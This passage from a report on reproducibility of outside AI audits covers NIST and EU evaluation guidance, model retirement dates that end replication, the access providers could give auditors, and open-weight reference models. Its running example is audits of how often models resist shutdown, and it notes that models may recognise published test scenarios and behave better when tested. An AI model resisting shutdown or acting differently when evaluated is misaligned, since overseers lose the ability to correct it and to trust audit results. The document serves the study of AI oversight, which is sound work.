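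Published guidance covers much of what the table lists, but most of it is about testing what a model can do. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

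In AI 800-3, its second document of 2026, NIST used a regression method to separate the sources of variation in the scores of 22 hosted models on three benchmarks. This helps a second auditor decide whether to reuse the original prompts, which checks the first result more precisely, or write new ones, which tests the broader claim.

The international network's guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, comes closest to matching the table. It recommends keeping full logs from both the tested model and the judge, and recording the model version, provider, code version, all settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. But it excludes "propensity evaluations", such as shutdown audits, which measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. To spot a faulty endpoint, it recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This works poorly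 for rare behaviour, because a few trial runs will nearly always show no positives, whether or not the endpoint is faulty.

According to the same guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A provider could aim to reproduce identical text, since it controls the weights and the servers. An outside auditor of a hosted model could not do this, so for outside audits reproducibility can only sensibly mean obtaining a compatible rate.

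Ortin's proposal of September 2026 is stricter about statistics. It requires a confidence interval, the number of runs, the stopping rule, the exact prompts, and the date and time. In an example comparing two models, Ortin gives the time of the test to the minute and lists the seed as unavailable for both. But the minimum list has no entry for full transcripts, excluded runs or evidence that the endpoint accepted the settings. This is a serious gap because a handful of excluded runs can change the conclusion of an audit of rare behaviour.

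Published test scenarios can end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on the shutdown scenario may recognise it and behave better than it otherwise would. ISED recommends keeping part of a test set private and distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. An auditor could publish the counts, the settings and a sample of scenarios, and deposit the full set with a trusted body that can repeat the test.

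### How retirement ends replication

Fresh runs become impossible when the provider shuts the model down. These are some of the dates that OpenAI has announced:

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

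GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 matter most for reproducing audits because they accept a custom temperature, which many published audits used. GPT-6 Luna accepts one only with reasoning off. It is also a different model, so running the old test on it would measure its own rate and could not confirm or refute the result for GPT-4o.

The dated versions of the models in the table will have lasted between 16 and 29 months, counting from the date in each name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, although it gave three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. An audit of a preview model could therefore be published too late for anyone to check it.

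In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), Chattopadhayay and Halder tested whether an AI agent makes better decisions when separate software tracks what the agent does not know. They used GPT-4o at temperature 0.3, with results from September 2026. They planned 300 test episodes per environment but ran 40, because running all 300 needed about 100,000 requests. Anyone who wants to complete the full plan on GPT-4o has until the model's shutdown on 14 January 2027. They also planned to repeat the work on an open-weight model, which would have remained usable after the shutdown. They cite that replication as confirmation in their abstract but explain later that they did not run it.

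An auditor who knows when a model will be shut down can prepare for it. OpenAI's interface can return this date, so a report can state how long replication will remain possible. To measure a trend, the auditor should run the old and new models side by side on the current version of the test while both still accept requests. After the shutdown, others can rescore the saved transcripts, but they cannot check how often the model would produce similar ones.

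### What providers could supply

Providers could make replication easier without giving outsiders the weights, most usefully by committing to keep snapshots available for longer. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not change. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 under both a plain name and a dated one in its interface reference, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol only under plain names. Without a dated name, a second auditor has less assurance that the weights are the same as those the first auditor tested. Even a fixed snapshot doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because the provider can still change the serving configuration.

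Keeping an old snapshot running is expensive because few customers use it. If it needed eight GPUs at an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour each, running it continuously would cost about $210,000 a year. Running it for one week every quarter, which is long enough for most replications, would cost about $16,000 a year. The largest models need more hardware and would cost more. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so the obstacle appears to be cost rather than technology. A provider might also hesitate to keep serving a model with known security flaws, but it could limit access to approved auditors.

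A configuration identifier, like the system fingerprint that OpenAI has deprecated, would cost much less. Auditors can now only guess which runs shared a serving state. With an identifier, they could group runs by configuration and test whether the rate differs between groups. Providers may not want competitors to see how often they change their systems, but a random-looking code would reveal only when the changes happened. A harder problem is that a large service may run many configurations at once, and if the identifier changed with every minor update, nearly every run would be in its own group.

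A deterministic mode with a working seed would restore exact replay. The mode slows generation slightly or severely, depending on the software. LMSYS recommends the mode in its own serving program mainly for debugging and reproducibility, which is how an auditor would use it. A provider could run it on separate servers to avoid slowing other customers. But the auditor would then be testing a setup that those customers never use, and would still need runs on the ordinary endpoint to estimate that endpoint's rate. A deterministic mode is therefore less useful than a long-lived snapshot for estimating a single rate.

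Token probabilities are the most sensitive item on the list. As Charnock and colleagues noted, they can reveal a model's size and architecture. They also make the model easier to copy, because the probabilities of many possible tokens are more useful for training an imitation than the single token sampled. Providers have good commercial reasons to withhold them from the public, but those reasons are weaker for a few vetted auditors who sign a contract, accept a limit on requests, and receive probabilities only at the points where the model selects an action.

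How much those auditors would gain depends on where the behaviour arises. If a reasoning model has a 1% chance of resisting at the final decision whatever its chain of thought, one request would reveal a probability that takes hundreds of runs to estimate by counting. If instead one chain of thought in 100 makes resistance certain and the rest rule it out, the probability at the final decision is always 0% or 100%, and the auditor needs as many runs as before. The probabilities would still make it much cheaper to detect changes in the endpoint.

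In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could have all four kinds of access, but being embedded doesn't guarantee any of them. An evaluator who can read internal documents but has to use the public endpoint would still be limited to the same fixed temperature as everyone else. The agreements would need to specify which snapshots evaluators can run, for how long, with which settings, and whether they can publish their counts. If only embedded evaluators can repeat a test, the public has to trust their account of it, so having a second team with the same access repeat the test would be more useful than a longer report from the first.

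### Open-weight models as a check on methods

Auditors can already get most of this access with open-weight models. They can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely, set the temperature, read the token probabilities and, with suitable software, replay a run exactly. LMSYS initially supported its deterministic mode only for models without mixture-of-experts layers, which excluded many of the largest open-weight models.

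Two auditors who get different rates on the shutdown test for a hosted model can both run the test on the same open-weight model, much as chemistry laboratories compare instruments by measuring the same known substance. If their rates also differ on the open-weight model, the likely cause is their test software, their judges or the way they run that model. If the rates match, a change in the hosted endpoint becomes a more plausible explanation for the original difference.

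The reference model should show the behaviour often, so that differences between the auditors' setups are easier to detect. If the model resists in 30% of one auditor's runs and 41% of the other's, about 300 runs per auditor give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditors must also run the model the same way, since compressed weights or a badly formatted prompt can change its behaviour. The international network warns that such errors are a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves.

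An auditor can also use an open-weight model to test the statistical methods. With 100,000 runs of a short scenario, they can measure a 1% rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. They can then draw many smaller audits of 300 runs and check how often each audit's interval contains that rate, or whether a method for finding rare events gives the right answer. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a hosted model, where conditions are worse. Passing is weaker evidence, because a hosted model's runs may depend on one another in ways that the auditor's own server does not reproduce. Even if the methods work well, the auditor cannot use the open-weight model's rate of resisting shutdown as an estimate of the hosted model's rate.
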